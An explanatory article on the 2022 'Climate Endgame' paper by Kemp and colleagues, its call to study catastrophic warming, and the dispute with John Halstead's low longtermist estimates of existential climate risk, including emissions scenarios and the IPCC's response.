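# "Climate Endgame" and the dispute over low estimates of catastrophic climate risk

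## What did "Climate Endgame" argue?

In August 2022 Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge and ten co-authors published "Climate Endgame" (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a perspective article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). It argued that researchers had dangerously neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, up to worldwide societal collapse and human extinction, and called for a research programme on them. The same month John Halstead, writing for effective altruists, put the indirect existential risk from climate change at about 1 in 100,000. "Indirect" here means that the immediate cause of harm is human conflict brought about by climate change, rather than heat or crop failure. "Climate Endgame" gives no probability of collapse or extinction to compare with Halstead's estimate.

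### Background

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where extra money or work does the most good. Some of its members are longtermists, who believe that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. So they worry especially about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A famine that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not count as an existential catastrophe if civilization recovered, because the loss of potential would not be permanent.

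Climate projections begin with an emissions scenario, an assumed path of future greenhouse gas emissions. The main scenarios in this dispute are SSP5-8.5 (very high, the successor to RCP8.5), SSP3-7.0 (high) and SSP2-4.5 (medium). The warming from each scenario depends heavily on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The best estimate of climate sensitivity is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C.

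That estimate comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. As Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024) explains, the IPCC assesses the published literature for 195 member countries, with working groups on physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. It does no research of its own. Governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line. A full assessment cycle takes five to seven years, during which the panel also issues special reports on single topics.

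### Why study the worst cases

Kemp and colleagues argue that people choosing climate policies need to know how bad the bad cases are, because they face "deep uncertainty", the paper's term for not knowing the probabilities of the outcomes, the exact chain of causes, or even the full range of what could happen. The paper mentions one decision rule, minimax, that ranks policies by their worst outcome alone. Unlikely catastrophes also matter to ordinary economic analysis, because extreme warming can significantly raise the estimated social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

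To weigh solar geoengineering against the warming it is meant to offset, for example, a government needs to know how likely and how severe the worst outcomes of each would be. Aerosols sprayed into the stratosphere would reflect sunlight and might improve the median outcome. But if the spraying stopped suddenly, rapid warming would follow, and that worst case could be worse than the warming the aerosols were meant to offset.

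"Climate Endgame" also proposes a political use for research on worst cases. It notes that the idea of nuclear winter galvanized public concern in 1983 and helped disarmament efforts, and expresses the hope that knowledge of climate worst cases could do something similar. This use fits a little awkwardly with the others, since it is as much a reason to publicize worst cases as to study them, and it gave one group of critics a basis for their objections.

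"We know least about the scenarios that matter most", Kemp said when the University of Cambridge presented the paper. "Climate Endgame" bases this claim partly on a contested count of how often IPCC reports mention warming of 3°C or more. It also cites a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, which found that only 189 (9%) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health impacts or of systemic risks such as migration, famine or conflict. The full review ended in 2013, with a rougher check up to 2017, so it was already old in 2022. Kemp and his colleagues found that the closest attempts at a full treatment of extinction or global catastrophe were popular science books. They attributed the neglect to the Paris Agreement, whose targets drew research toward 1.5°C and 2°C, to a professional culture of avoiding drama, and to the difficulty of modelling risks that interact.

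### Four reasons for concern

The first reason "Climate Endgame" gives is that climate change played a role in the collapse or transformation of numerous past societies and in each of the five mass extinctions in the fossil record. Human societies are also adapted to a narrow range of climates, and population density has long peaked where the mean annual temperature is about 13°C. It is doubtful how far the historical cases apply today, and "Climate Endgame" itself urges caution in using them. Modern food trade can cushion a regional harvest failure that would have ruined an isolated kingdom, but a trade network with a few dominant hubs can also spread the damage.

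Next, climate change could set off other catastrophes, such as international conflict or the spread of infectious disease.

The third reason is systemic risk, the potential for individual disruptions to spread until a whole system fails. Economic damage, lost land and shortages of food and water might each be bearable alone but together cause failures in many countries at once. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 is the model for this kind of risk. On a smaller scale, a cyclone might destroy a region's power grid, and the heat wave that follows might then kill people who would otherwise have had cooling. Kemp and colleagues call a chain in which one harm sets off others a risk cascade.

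Finally, "Climate Endgame" uses the term "latent risk" for a danger that stays dormant until conditions change. A world that copes with 3°C of warming in peacetime might not cope with it after a nuclear war. Climate change could then do the most harm by preventing recovery from a disaster it did not cause.

These are grounds for suspicion, but Kemp and his co-authors do not trace a complete path from a given level of warming to human extinction. They propose a research agenda because, they say, nobody has studied such paths properly.

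### The definitions

Since writers use "catastrophic climate change" to mean many things, Kemp and colleagues propose a vocabulary. The terms that matter most for the dispute are these:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | A rise in mean global surface temperature of 3°C or more above preindustrial levels by 2100 |
| Global decimation risk | The probability, over a given span of years or decades, of losing 10% or more of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical global systems such as food |
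| Global catastrophic risk | The same, with a loss of 25% of the world's population |
| Extinction threat | A plausible and significant contributor to the total risk of human extinction |
| Societal collapse | Significant sociopolitical fragmentation, state failure or both, along with a relatively rapid, enduring and significant loss of capital and of the system's identity; deaths and illness can rise on a large scale as a result |
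| Endgame territory | Levels of warming and of societal fragility judged probable enough to make climate change an extinction threat |

"Climate Endgame" gives four reasons for choosing 3°C. That much warming is well beyond the agreed international targets, and all five of the IPCC's broad "reasons for concern" reach high or very high risk between 2°C and 3°C. At 3°C, self-amplifying changes also become a much greater danger, and the impacts become far more uncertain.

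"Climate Endgame" deliberately omits "existential risk" from its table. The term is usually defined in terms of a lasting loss of humanity's long-term potential, and nobody can say what would count as such a loss without first saying what humanity ought to become. The paper supports a democratic debate about that question but argues that scientists need not wait for it, because they can study how billions might die without a theory of human potential. It concludes that the existing definition is "not a solid foundation for a scientific inquiry".

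The choice matters for any comparison with Halstead. If warming contributed to the deaths of a quarter of humanity and the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, "Climate Endgame" would class the event as a global catastrophe, but an estimate of existential risk would exclude it. The risk of existential catastrophe could therefore be very low even if the risk of global catastrophe were much higher.

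The replacement terms are also imprecise, and "Climate Endgame" acknowledges most of the problems. It says that the words "plausible" and "significant", as applied to risks and contributors, are necessarily ambiguous. The 10% and 25% thresholds are partly arbitrary. The lower is meant to mark a loss with historical precedent, and the higher a loss without one. The definition of extinction threat depends entirely on the two ambiguous words. The definition of endgame territory depends on extinction threat and on a further judgement about what is "sufficiently probable", so nobody could yet say where that territory begins.

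### Two figures and their assumptions

"Climate Endgame" projected that by 2070 about 2 billion people would live in places with a mean annual temperature above 29°C. Only 30 million people do now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf Coast, and such places cover 0.8% of the Earth's land surface. Kemp and colleagues reached the 2 billion figure by overlaying population projections from the SSP3 scenario on temperatures for 2060–2080 from nine climate models under the matching SSP3-7.0 scenario, which has about 2.8°C of warming by then.

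The result therefore depends on both the population scenario and emissions. It counts people exposed to the heat rather than deaths, and it uses projected populations without allowing for people moving away from the heat. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, later granted that emissions as high as SSP3-7.0 appear unlikely, but maintained that strong feedbacks could still produce the same temperatures. *Climate Endgame* also compared the hot zone with a 2021 index of fragile states and found a striking overlap, but the index measures only present fragility, so it is a rough guide to 2070.

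The other figure is for maize. Kemp and colleagues write that for the top four maize-producing regions, which account for 87% of production, the yearly likelihood of losses above 10% jumps from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. They take these numbers from Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues (2018), *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks*, but misdescribe them slightly. The 87% is the share of world maize exports that comes from the four largest exporting countries (the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine), and the probability is that all four suffer such losses in the same year. For the four largest producers, which include China instead of Ukraine and account for 68% of world production, the probability is 6.1% at 2°C and 86.6% at 4°C, so the error hardly affects the argument.

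Tigchelaar and colleagues fitted statistical models to yields and weather from 1980 to 2008, added the warming to the observed climate, and calculated how often each country's most productive maize area would fall more than 10% below its 1999–2008 average. At 2°C the yearly chance is 68.6% for the United States, 38.7% for Brazil, 50.0% for Argentina and 51.8% for Ukraine. They assumed that weather varies independently between the regions, so the joint chance is the product:

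0.686 × 0.387 × 0.500 × 0.518 ≈ 0.069

At 4°C the four chances are 100%, 90.5%, 96.9% and 98.2%, and their product is 86%. If bad years tend to hit several of these countries together, the 7% figure is too low.

The 86% reflects a lasting fall in average harvests, not the chance of a freak year. The baseline is the yield of 1999–2008, and at 4°C average US production falls by 46%, so practically every American harvest counts as a loss. That would be bad for the food supply, perhaps worse than an occasional shock, but it would happen over decades, giving farmers and plant breeders time to respond. The study allows for almost none of that response, because it holds technology and management constant. It also leaves rainfall patterns unchanged and excludes any fertilizing effect of extra carbon dioxide, which is probably small for maize. But versions of the model with curved rather than straight-line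 responses gave even greater losses. Tigchelaar and colleagues also warn that 4°C takes many places well outside the temperatures on which they could test their models. They measure warming from the 1980–1999 average rather than from preindustrial times, so their 4°C is a hotter world than the 4°C in most climate policy.

### The research agenda

Kemp and colleagues divide the proposed work into four strands. The first is physical and covers what states the Earth could settle into under extreme warming, over centuries as well as by 2100, and whether climate change could drive a mass extinction. The longer timescale matters for ice sheets, for example. In one modelling study, about 2°C of warming triggers irreversible loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and 6°C to 9°C could trigger a slow loss of ice in East Antarctica that would raise sea level by more than 40 metres.

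A second strand concerns how climate change could kill or sicken people in very large numbers. The likely "four horsemen" are famine and undernutrition, extreme weather, conflict, and diseases carried by insects and other vectors. "Climate Endgame" calls for models run at higher temperatures and over longer periods, and for health assessments that count deaths from causes such as a climate-triggered spike in food prices.

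The third strand, societal fragility, covers how societies withstand stress or fail under it, and how their responses can make matters worse. According to Tigchelaar and colleagues, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine banned maize exports during the food crisis of 2006–2008, which cut world supply further. Historical collapses are evidence for this strand if researchers examine how the effect of a climate shock varies with wealth, inequality and government. Kemp later wrote a book on the history of societal collapse, *Goliath's Curse* (2025).

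The last strand would combine the others in an "integrated catastrophe assessment". Researchers would map the links between risks, partly by asking experts, then run standardized catastrophic scenarios through the resulting network to see where shortages or drastic reactions appear. They could start from models built to understand the 2007–2008 financial crash. Kemp and colleagues expect "rough probabilistic guides" at best, so even the completed agenda might never produce a figure comparable to 1 in 100,000. They want citizens to deliberate over the results.

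### First reactions

Most early commentators liked the proposal but disagreed with parts of it. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios* (2022) contains two comments. Nigel Arnell, a climate scientist at Reading, found the authors "broadly right" but thought more studies of high emissions exist than they recognize, though he agreed that those studies tend to cover only direct impacts. Joeri Rogelj of Imperial College London pointed out that the piece offers no answers or new data yet, and rejected the idea that it is doomist.

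PNAS also published a letter from Kelman (2022), *Connecting disciplines and decades*, and a reply. Kelman, a disaster researcher whose field has studied rare, terrible events since at least the 1970s, noted that few of the citations in "Climate Endgame" date from the twentieth century. He also objected to its "uncritical" use of tipping points, citing evidence against general thresholds in ecology. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kelman*, answered that they had written a perspective, not a catalogue, and that little of the older work is about human extinction. Both can be right, because disaster researchers have the methods but have seldom applied them to extinction. On tipping points, each side cited its own literature and did not take the argument further.

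Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, feared that the agenda would make climate change look unsolvable and lead people to give up. They proposed working instead with communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people, using shared local data, simulations and mutual aid. In their *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues called the two programmes complementary and said that no strong evidence links discussion of extreme risks to fatalism. They noted that one of Bhowmik and colleagues' own sources had found worry to be the best single predictor of support for climate action. This is a fair point, but they also described the research on fearful and hopeful messages as mixed, which gives little support to their own hope that worst cases will galvanize people.

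### The IPCC special report

Kemp and colleagues wanted the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change, a subject none of its fourteen special reports had covered. They suggested broadening a report on tipping points that had already been proposed for the seventh assessment. Their model was the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, which prompted both research and public concern. In a letter responding to the paper, Ruhl and Craig preferred an independent government science agency. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Ruhl and Craig*, conceded that the IPCC is slow and that consensus there tends toward "lowest-common-denominator outcomes", but argued that few bodies can match its legitimacy.

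The IPCC did not take up the proposal, though the narrower idea of a special report on tipping points came fairly close. When the secretariat asked member countries about extra reports, 65 replied, and tipping points drew the most support (IPCC, 2024). According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Argentina and Spain backed a report on tipping points when the panel met in Istanbul in January 2024 to decide, while the Netherlands and Denmark wanted one that also covered overshooting the temperature targets. The United States replied that the working groups could cover such topics in their main reports, and China opposed any additional special report, to limit the authors' workload. Discussion turned to adaptation, but no topic won consensus. The final plan contains only one special report, on cities, which the panel had agreed to in the previous cycle.

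The IPCC's main assessment covers part of the subject. Its *AR7 WGI Chapter outlines* (2026) assigns Chapter 8 of the physical science report to abrupt changes, tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events. The plenary that approved the outlines postponed a decision on an expert meeting about the same topics, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*. However, the IPCC co-sponsored a workshop on them in Paris in November 2025, and the WMO published the workshop's report as *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026). Chapter 8 addresses the first strand of the agenda because it deals with the Earth system, but mass mortality and societal collapse are outside the scope of a physical science report.

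Its publication date is still undecided. In October 2026, governments meeting in Ethiopia failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timeline (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). They left with four options, all of which put the physical science report in April or May 2028 and differ mainly over the other two reports (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, 2026). By 4 December, governments had agreed on a budget for 2027 and again postponed a decision on the dates (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

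## How did longtermist researchers reach such low estimates?

Halstead (2023) makes the most detailed argument for a low estimate in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, a report of more than 400 pages first released in August 2022. He wrote it as research for *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's book arguing for longtermism. Halstead starts with emissions and the warming they would cause, then considers direct harm from heat and crop failure, and finally war.

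He estimated direct and indirect risk separately. For direct risk, he built several models of human extinction and struggled to get the probability above 1 in 100,000 over all future time. For indirect risk, his best guess at the chance of an existential catastrophe is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000.

### Emissions and fuel

Halstead distinguishes predictions he would bet on from warnings about what will happen if policy never improves. Many emissions scenarios are warnings, but estimating risk requires predictions. He would bet on RCP4.5, the older counterpart of SSP2-4.5, because clean technology has become cheaper and climate policy stronger. He puts the most likely warming on current policy at 2.7°C and the chance of 4°C at about 5%.

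The worst case depends on how much fossil fuel there is to burn. Some researchers assume that the remaining deposits, mostly coal, hold 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes of carbon. Halstead objects that much of this is not recoverable, and that estimates of the recoverable amount range from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes. Three trillion tonnes is about seven times what humanity emitted from fossil fuels and cement between 1750 and 2017. Burning that much would most likely cause 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C.

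But Halstead puts the chance of that happening at only 1 in 500,000. It would take several centuries and require both a big advance in coal extraction and a dramatic slowdown in low-carbon technology. The estimate of direct risk relies heavily on this probability, but it is a judgement about energy policy over several hundred years, and it is hard to see how anyone could check it.

### Could warming kill everyone directly?

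Halstead thinks the most plausible direct route to extinction is a feedback that makes the planet uninhabitable. In a runaway greenhouse, the air holds so much water vapour that the Earth cannot shed heat as fast as it absorbs it. In a moist greenhouse, the atmosphere becomes hot and wet, and the planet gradually loses its water to space. Toby Ord, a philosopher, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that climate change had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. Halstead, who did some of the research for that part of the book, says Ord's figure rests largely on these two possibilities and considers it several orders of magnitude too high.

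Halstead's main reason is that there is too little fossil fuel to cause a runaway greenhouse. In climate models, a runaway greenhouse needs a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 3,000 parts per million (ppm). The concentration was 415 ppm when he wrote, and burning 3 trillion tonnes of carbon would raise it to about 1,600 ppm.

Halstead also appeals to past climates. The Earth has been at least 17°C hotter than now several times without a runaway greenhouse. Since the start of the Cretaceous, 145 million years ago, hot periods and rapid warming have not coincided with ecological disaster. Earlier ones did, and four of the five mass extinctions cited in "Climate Endgame" happened before the Cretaceous. He attributes those earlier disasters to geography and ecology peculiar to the time, when most land formed a single continent. This is good evidence against a runaway greenhouse but much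 weaker evidence about the risk to people because, as Halstead concedes, the animals that lived through those hot periods did not depend on agriculture.

The argument about the moist greenhouse is weaker. When Halstead posted *Climate Change & Longtermism* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that his threshold, an average temperature of 67°C, was wrong because it describes a planet already in a moist greenhouse, while the point of no return might come after only 10°C of warming. Halstead agreed that the passage needed revising, though he still thought Ord's estimate was too high. If the reader is right, burning all the fuel could bring the Earth close to the threshold, and the argument would depend mostly on the 1 in 500,000 figure.

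Halstead is more worried about clouds. In a 2019 model by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, the low clouds that shade subtropical oceans break up once carbon dioxide passes about 1,200 ppm, adding 8°C to the 5°C of warming that has occurred by then. Scientists disagree about how plausible the result is, and under other assumptions the threshold could be as high as 2,200 ppm. Halstead says he cannot rule it out, but he puts the chance of reaching 1,200 ppm before 2100 at below 0.1%, since even RCP8.5 reaches only about 900 ppm by then. Even at 0.1%, cloud loss this century would need a greater than 1% chance of killing everyone to add more than 1 in 100,000 to the risk of extinction.

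He doubts that it would kill everyone, though he thinks that in a world 13°C hotter, heat would make the tropics and subtropics essentially uninhabitable and crops would die in regions that now support billions of people. Farming would continue in places such as Canada and Russia, and civilization would survive "albeit greatly diminished". He thinks hundreds of millions of people could plausibly die, and a garbled sentence in the chapter on tipping points may put the toll in the billions.

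Other tipping points could be terrible without threatening extinction. A collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, would probably weaken the Indian and West African monsoons. The modelled chance of a collapse is 1–5% for 4°C of warming, which Halstead thinks is probably too low.

Halstead argues that climate change will make harvests smaller than they would otherwise have been, but that people will still consume more food on average than they do today, even at 4°C. This is compatible with the heavy maize losses that Tigchelaar and colleagues calculated, because they held farming technology constant and Halstead expects it to improve. However, the study he uses to illustrate the point in his summary projects food demand only to 2050, well before the world could plausibly reach 4°C. Average food consumption can also rise while the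 poorest people go hungry.

### Economic damage

Halstead uses estimates of economic damage to check whether warming could bring down civilization. Economists make these estimates in two main ways. In bottom-up studies, they calculate losses sector by sector and feed them into a model of the economy. Takakura and colleagues (2019), for example, included flooding, crop losses, undernourishment, deaths from heat and the cost of lost working time. In top-down studies, economists infer the total effect from past relationships between temperature and output. At 4°C of warming, the bottom-up studies give a loss of about 5% of world GDP, and some top-down studies give about 25%. Both figures are relative to a world without climate change, not to today's economy.

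Halstead prefers the bottom-up figure. He finds that top-down results vary widely with the choice of model, rest on questionable statistical assumptions and exclude several important impacts. Many also use the effects of unusually hot years to predict the effects of a permanently hotter climate, to which people would have time to adapt. He used to be critical of climate-economy models in general, but changed his mind partly because he now thinks warming above 4.4°C, where the damage estimates were mostly guesswork, is unlikely.

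He concedes that even the best bottom-up models understate the costs, because they leave out tipping points and conflict and do not explicitly model how warming affects economic growth and technological progress. These omissions matter more for catastrophic risk than for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because adding up separate losses to agriculture, health and energy is unlikely to show a collapse.

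Estimates for poor countries vary enormously with the method. Halstead compares three studies of India and Pakistan at 4°C of warming: two bottom-up studies, by Takakura and colleagues and by Kompas and colleagues, and a pessimistic top-down study by Burke and colleagues.

| Study | India in 2100, compared with no climate change | India in 2100, compared with today | Pakistan in 2100, compared with no climate change | Pakistan in 2100, compared with today |
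|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takakura | −8% | +1,595% | −8% | +2,200% |
| Kompas | −15% | +1,466% | −9% | +2,175% |
| Burke | −80% | +268% | −80% | +400% |

The calculation assumes that, without climate change, income per person would grow about 18-fold in India and 25-fold in Pakistan by 2100. On that assumption, Indians and Pakistanis would be several times richer than today even if climate change destroyed 80% of their potential income. So the claim that living standards will rise anyway depends more on assumed growth than on either method of estimating damage. Halstead himself notes that many low- and middle-income countries have had essentially no sustained improvement in living standards, and he thinks a significant fraction of them could end up worse off than now.

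A reader of the forum post also pointed out that most of these studies stop at 2100, while someone who cares about the next thousand years should count later damage too. Halstead replied that the period up to 2100 is still informative, because anyone who expects climate change to destroy civilization this century should see signs of it in the models. Another reader added that a much richer world could afford to remove carbon dioxide from the air. That depends on continued growth, which a pandemic or a nuclear war could interrupt.

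### The model of great power war

Halstead's indirect estimate covers one chain of events, in which climate change causes a war between major powers that leads to an existential catastrophe. He thinks climate change would most plausibly lead to such a war by damaging agriculture, causing civil conflict that makes war between states more likely.

He assumes all of the risk comes from two pairs of countries, India and Pakistan, and India and China. He excludes the United States and China because the likely causes of a war between them, Taiwan and China's rise, have little to do with climate change. He excludes the United States and Russia for a similar reason. India and Pakistan are the most exposed pair, since both are hot countries where about 40% of workers are in agriculture. They also have nuclear weapons and a long dispute over Kashmir.

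The second half of the model covers the damage a war could do. Halstead follows Ord in thinking that most existential risk this century comes from new technology, which countries in conflict might develop recklessly or use as weapons. He lists Ord's estimates as 10 percentage points for AI, 3 for engineered pandemics, 3 for unforeseen risks, 3 for other risks of human origin and 0.1 for nuclear war. When a reader asked about this assumption, Halstead said he largely took it as given.

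His pessimistic case uses the following inputs, among others:

- Climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan.
- Civil conflict accounts for 20% of the risk of war between them this century.
- Conflict between India and Pakistan accounts for 10% of the AI risk that comes from great power war, 30% of the pandemic risk and 20% of the risk from other human causes.

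The first input is close to the estimate in a meta-analysis of climate and conflict by Burke and colleagues. The effect they found would mean about 50% more civil conflict at 2°C, so climate change would account for a third of the new total. Halstead thinks their estimate is too high, probably by a factor of two or more.

Multiplying the first two inputs gives climate change about 7% of the responsibility for a war between India and Pakistan. To see how high the result could go, suppose that great power war were behind all of the technological risk in Ord's list:

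0.067 × (0.10 × 10 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 6) ≈ 0.2 percentage points

That is about 1 in 500, before adding anything for India and China. Halstead's ceiling of 1 in 1,000 is half that, so his pessimistic case is fairly pessimistic given the structure of his estimate. His best guess, which comes from a linked spreadsheet, is a hundred times lower than the ceiling.

The exclusion of the United States seems harder to defend. Halstead calls climate change a weak lever on relations between the United States and China, but a weak lever still has some effect, and he thinks almost all of the AI risk from great power war involves those two countries. To use made-up but not extreme numbers, if conflict between them contributed one percentage point of existential risk and climate change was responsible for 1% of that conflict, the resulting risk would be 1 in 10,000, ten times his best guess.

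Halstead also deals with economic damage too quickly here. He argues that even if 4°C of warming cost India and Pakistan 40% of GDP, a 5% chance of it amounts to an expected loss of only 2%, which is small compared with the other causes of war. But this leaves out the damage in the other 95% of cases, even though 2.5°C of warming would cost 50% of income if Burke and colleagues are right. He also treats a small chance of a very large loss like a certain small loss, though the two may affect the risk of war differently.

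### What the other estimates measure

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, guessed in its climate profile that the contribution of climate change to other existential risks was "something like 1 in 1,000", and at most ten times the direct risk of extinction. MacAskill's best-known claim on the subject, made in *What We Owe the Future*, is that farming could survive even 15°C of warming.

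| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Halstead, direct | At most about 1 in 100,000 | Extinction from physical effects, over all time |
| Halstead, indirect | About 1 in 100,000, with a ceiling of about 1 in 1,000 | Existential catastrophe through great power war |
| Ord | 1 in 1,000 | Existential catastrophe in the next 100 years |
| 80,000 Hours | About 1 in 1,000 | Contribution to other existential risks |
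| MacAskill | 15°C | Warming at which farming would still be possible |

Ord and 80,000 Hours give the same estimate but agree on little else, and Halstead's upper bound on indirect risk is just as high.

In the 2023 book chapter *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp accuses Ord and MacAskill of asking whether the Earth would remain habitable or farmable instead of the harder, more important question of whether climate change could cause extinction or the collapse of society. This is a fair criticism of the 15°C claim, because in Halstead's own account of a world 13°C hotter, farming survives, but not in the regions that feed billions of people. The criticism also applies to Ord's estimate if Halstead is right that it depends mostly on the loss of the Earth's water. It applies less to Halstead, who considers war, economic decline and possible collapse but finds them unlikely to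 lead to an existential catastrophe.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, discussed the 15°C claim in a 2022 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Kemp attacked the claim there, as did Tim Lenton, an Earth system scientist who also co-wrote "Climate Endgame". Torres also wrote that anyone who read Halstead or 80,000 Hours would come away with "a rosy picture of the climate crisis". One reader replied that Torres's own sources contradicted this. The reader has a point about Halstead, who calls climate change one of the most important problems in the world and wants governments to spend more on it.

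### Who checked the report?

A 2025 blog post, *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, described the report as "thoroughly vetted by 19 experts" and concluded that the chance of climate change killing everyone was very near zero. Some readers doubted that such confidence was justified. One put the risk between 0.01% and 0.1%, at least ten times Halstead's figure.

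Halstead makes a similar complaint about an estimate by Burke and colleagues of the effect of heat on violence. He finds it "implausibly precise" because they calculated it by assuming their model was correct, when the model was the main source of doubt. The same complaint could apply to his own figure for direct risk.

The 19 reviewers included climate scientists, economists and a conflict researcher, along with several people from effective altruist organisations and one from Extinction Rebellion. Most of the specialists checked the sections closest to their own fields. Halstead paid the experts from outside effective altruism and says he accepted the vast majority of their proposed revisions. But he alone decided whether to publish, so this was not peer review in the usual sense. Peter Watson, a climate scientist at Bristol, said he had checked his parts much as he would a journal article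 but could not vouch for the rest as an expert.

The reviewers Halstead listed did not necessarily agree with him. One, Goodwin Gibbins, was a co-author of "Climate Endgame", and another, Matthew Burgess, later became one of its critics. Halstead recalled that Keith Wiebe, a food policy researcher, disagreed with some of his claims about agriculture under extreme warming, and that Danny Bressler, an economist, may have disagreed with his assessment of Burke and colleagues. A forum reader asked Halstead to publish all the reviewers' comments, as the IPCC does. He had already asked a couple of reviewers for permission and received no answer, but he agreed to ask the others.

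## How likely is extreme warming, and has research neglected it?

Halstead's low estimates rely partly on his view that the world will probably avoid the hottest outcomes. "Climate Endgame" sounds much less confident about that, but the two sides are closer on the probabilities than they appear. "Climate Endgame" also argues that researchers have neglected high warming, which is a separate question because the amount of research on an outcome need not match its likelihood.

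### Warming by 2100

Kemp and colleagues wrote that the current trajectory leads to warming of between 2.1°C and 3.9°C by 2100. Halstead put the most likely warming on current policy at 2.7°C, with about a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. These forecasts are nearly the same, though the first looks alarming and the second reassuring. Kemp and colleagues took their range from a 2021 study by the statisticians Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery, who gave it as a 90% range around a median of 2.8°C. That leaves about a 5% chance of more than 3.9°C, close to Halstead's estimate for 4°C.

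Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected to the range in a letter to PNAS. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke (2022) points out that the range rests on emissions data only up to 2015. He prefers an upper estimate of 2.9°C, based on 2021 data, from the Climate Action Tracker, a project that calculates the warming implied by government policies. Kemp and colleagues should probably have used newer data, but 2.9°C is too low for an upper limit. The range for current policies in the Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) is 2.2°C to 3.4°C.

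Central projections of warming have recently stopped falling. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered its projection under current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C. The 2026 edition left it at 2.8°C, or 2.6°C if countries fulfil their latest pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The Climate Action Tracker raised its own projection from 2.6°C to 2.7°C, mostly because its analysts had updated their data, and they say climate action has stalled for five years. So Halstead's central forecast has held up well, but the stronger policies he expected have not yet lowered it.

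The tracker's 2.7°C is a median, so warming on current policies has an even chance of exceeding it. "Climate Endgame" sets the threshold for extreme climate change at 3°C. If the upper half of Liu and Raftery's distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the chance of passing 3°C is a little under 40%, and the chance of passing 4°C is about 4%. Someone could therefore accept all of Halstead's temperature figures and still think extreme climate change, on this definition, is quite likely.

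### The end of RCP8.5

Climate modellers are now retiring SSP5-8.5, the worst-case emissions scenario behind many of the most alarming projections. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the emissions scenarios for CMIP7, the next round of coordinated climate model runs, which will inform the IPCC's reports. None of them is as high as SSP5-8.5, which is now "implausible", as Cockerill (2026) reported in *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario*.

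In the new high scenario, governments roll back clean energy policy and the world warms by a central estimate of about 3.5°C by 2100, according to Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*. Warming could still exceed 4°C if the climate turns out to be more sensitive than expected, as IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* notes. Reaching 4°C this century would therefore take both a policy rollback and higher climate sensitivity than expected.

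Only part of the difference between the old worst case and today's projections is progress. RCP8.5 is 1.7°C hotter in 2100 than the new medium scenario, but it was always meant to be a worst case. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* compares the medium scenario with the average of the IPCC's baseline scenarios, about 3.5°C, and finds that policy and technology have cut expected warming by around 0.7°C. Halstead writes that current policy once seemed likely to bring 4°C, with a more than 10% chance of 6°C. Some of the improvement he describes may be a correction to forecasts that were too high.

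In *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, Pielke (2026) updated his earlier work with Burgess and Ritchie. He kept only scenarios that fit recent emissions and near-term projections, and none had median warming above 3°C. The middle of his range is 2.1°C, well below the UNEP and Climate Action Tracker figures. But the 3°C limit applies only to the medians, and actual warming under any scenario could be higher or lower than its median.

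"Climate Endgame" offers two reasons not to dismiss RCP8.5. One is that it matched cumulative emissions up to that point better than the other scenarios. This is weak evidence about 2100, because the scenarios differ little in their early decades and a great deal later. In RCP8.5, carbon dioxide emissions more than double by the end of the century, but emissions growth has been slowing. Greenhouse gas emissions rose by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 but only 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), and the 2025 total was about the same as in 2024.

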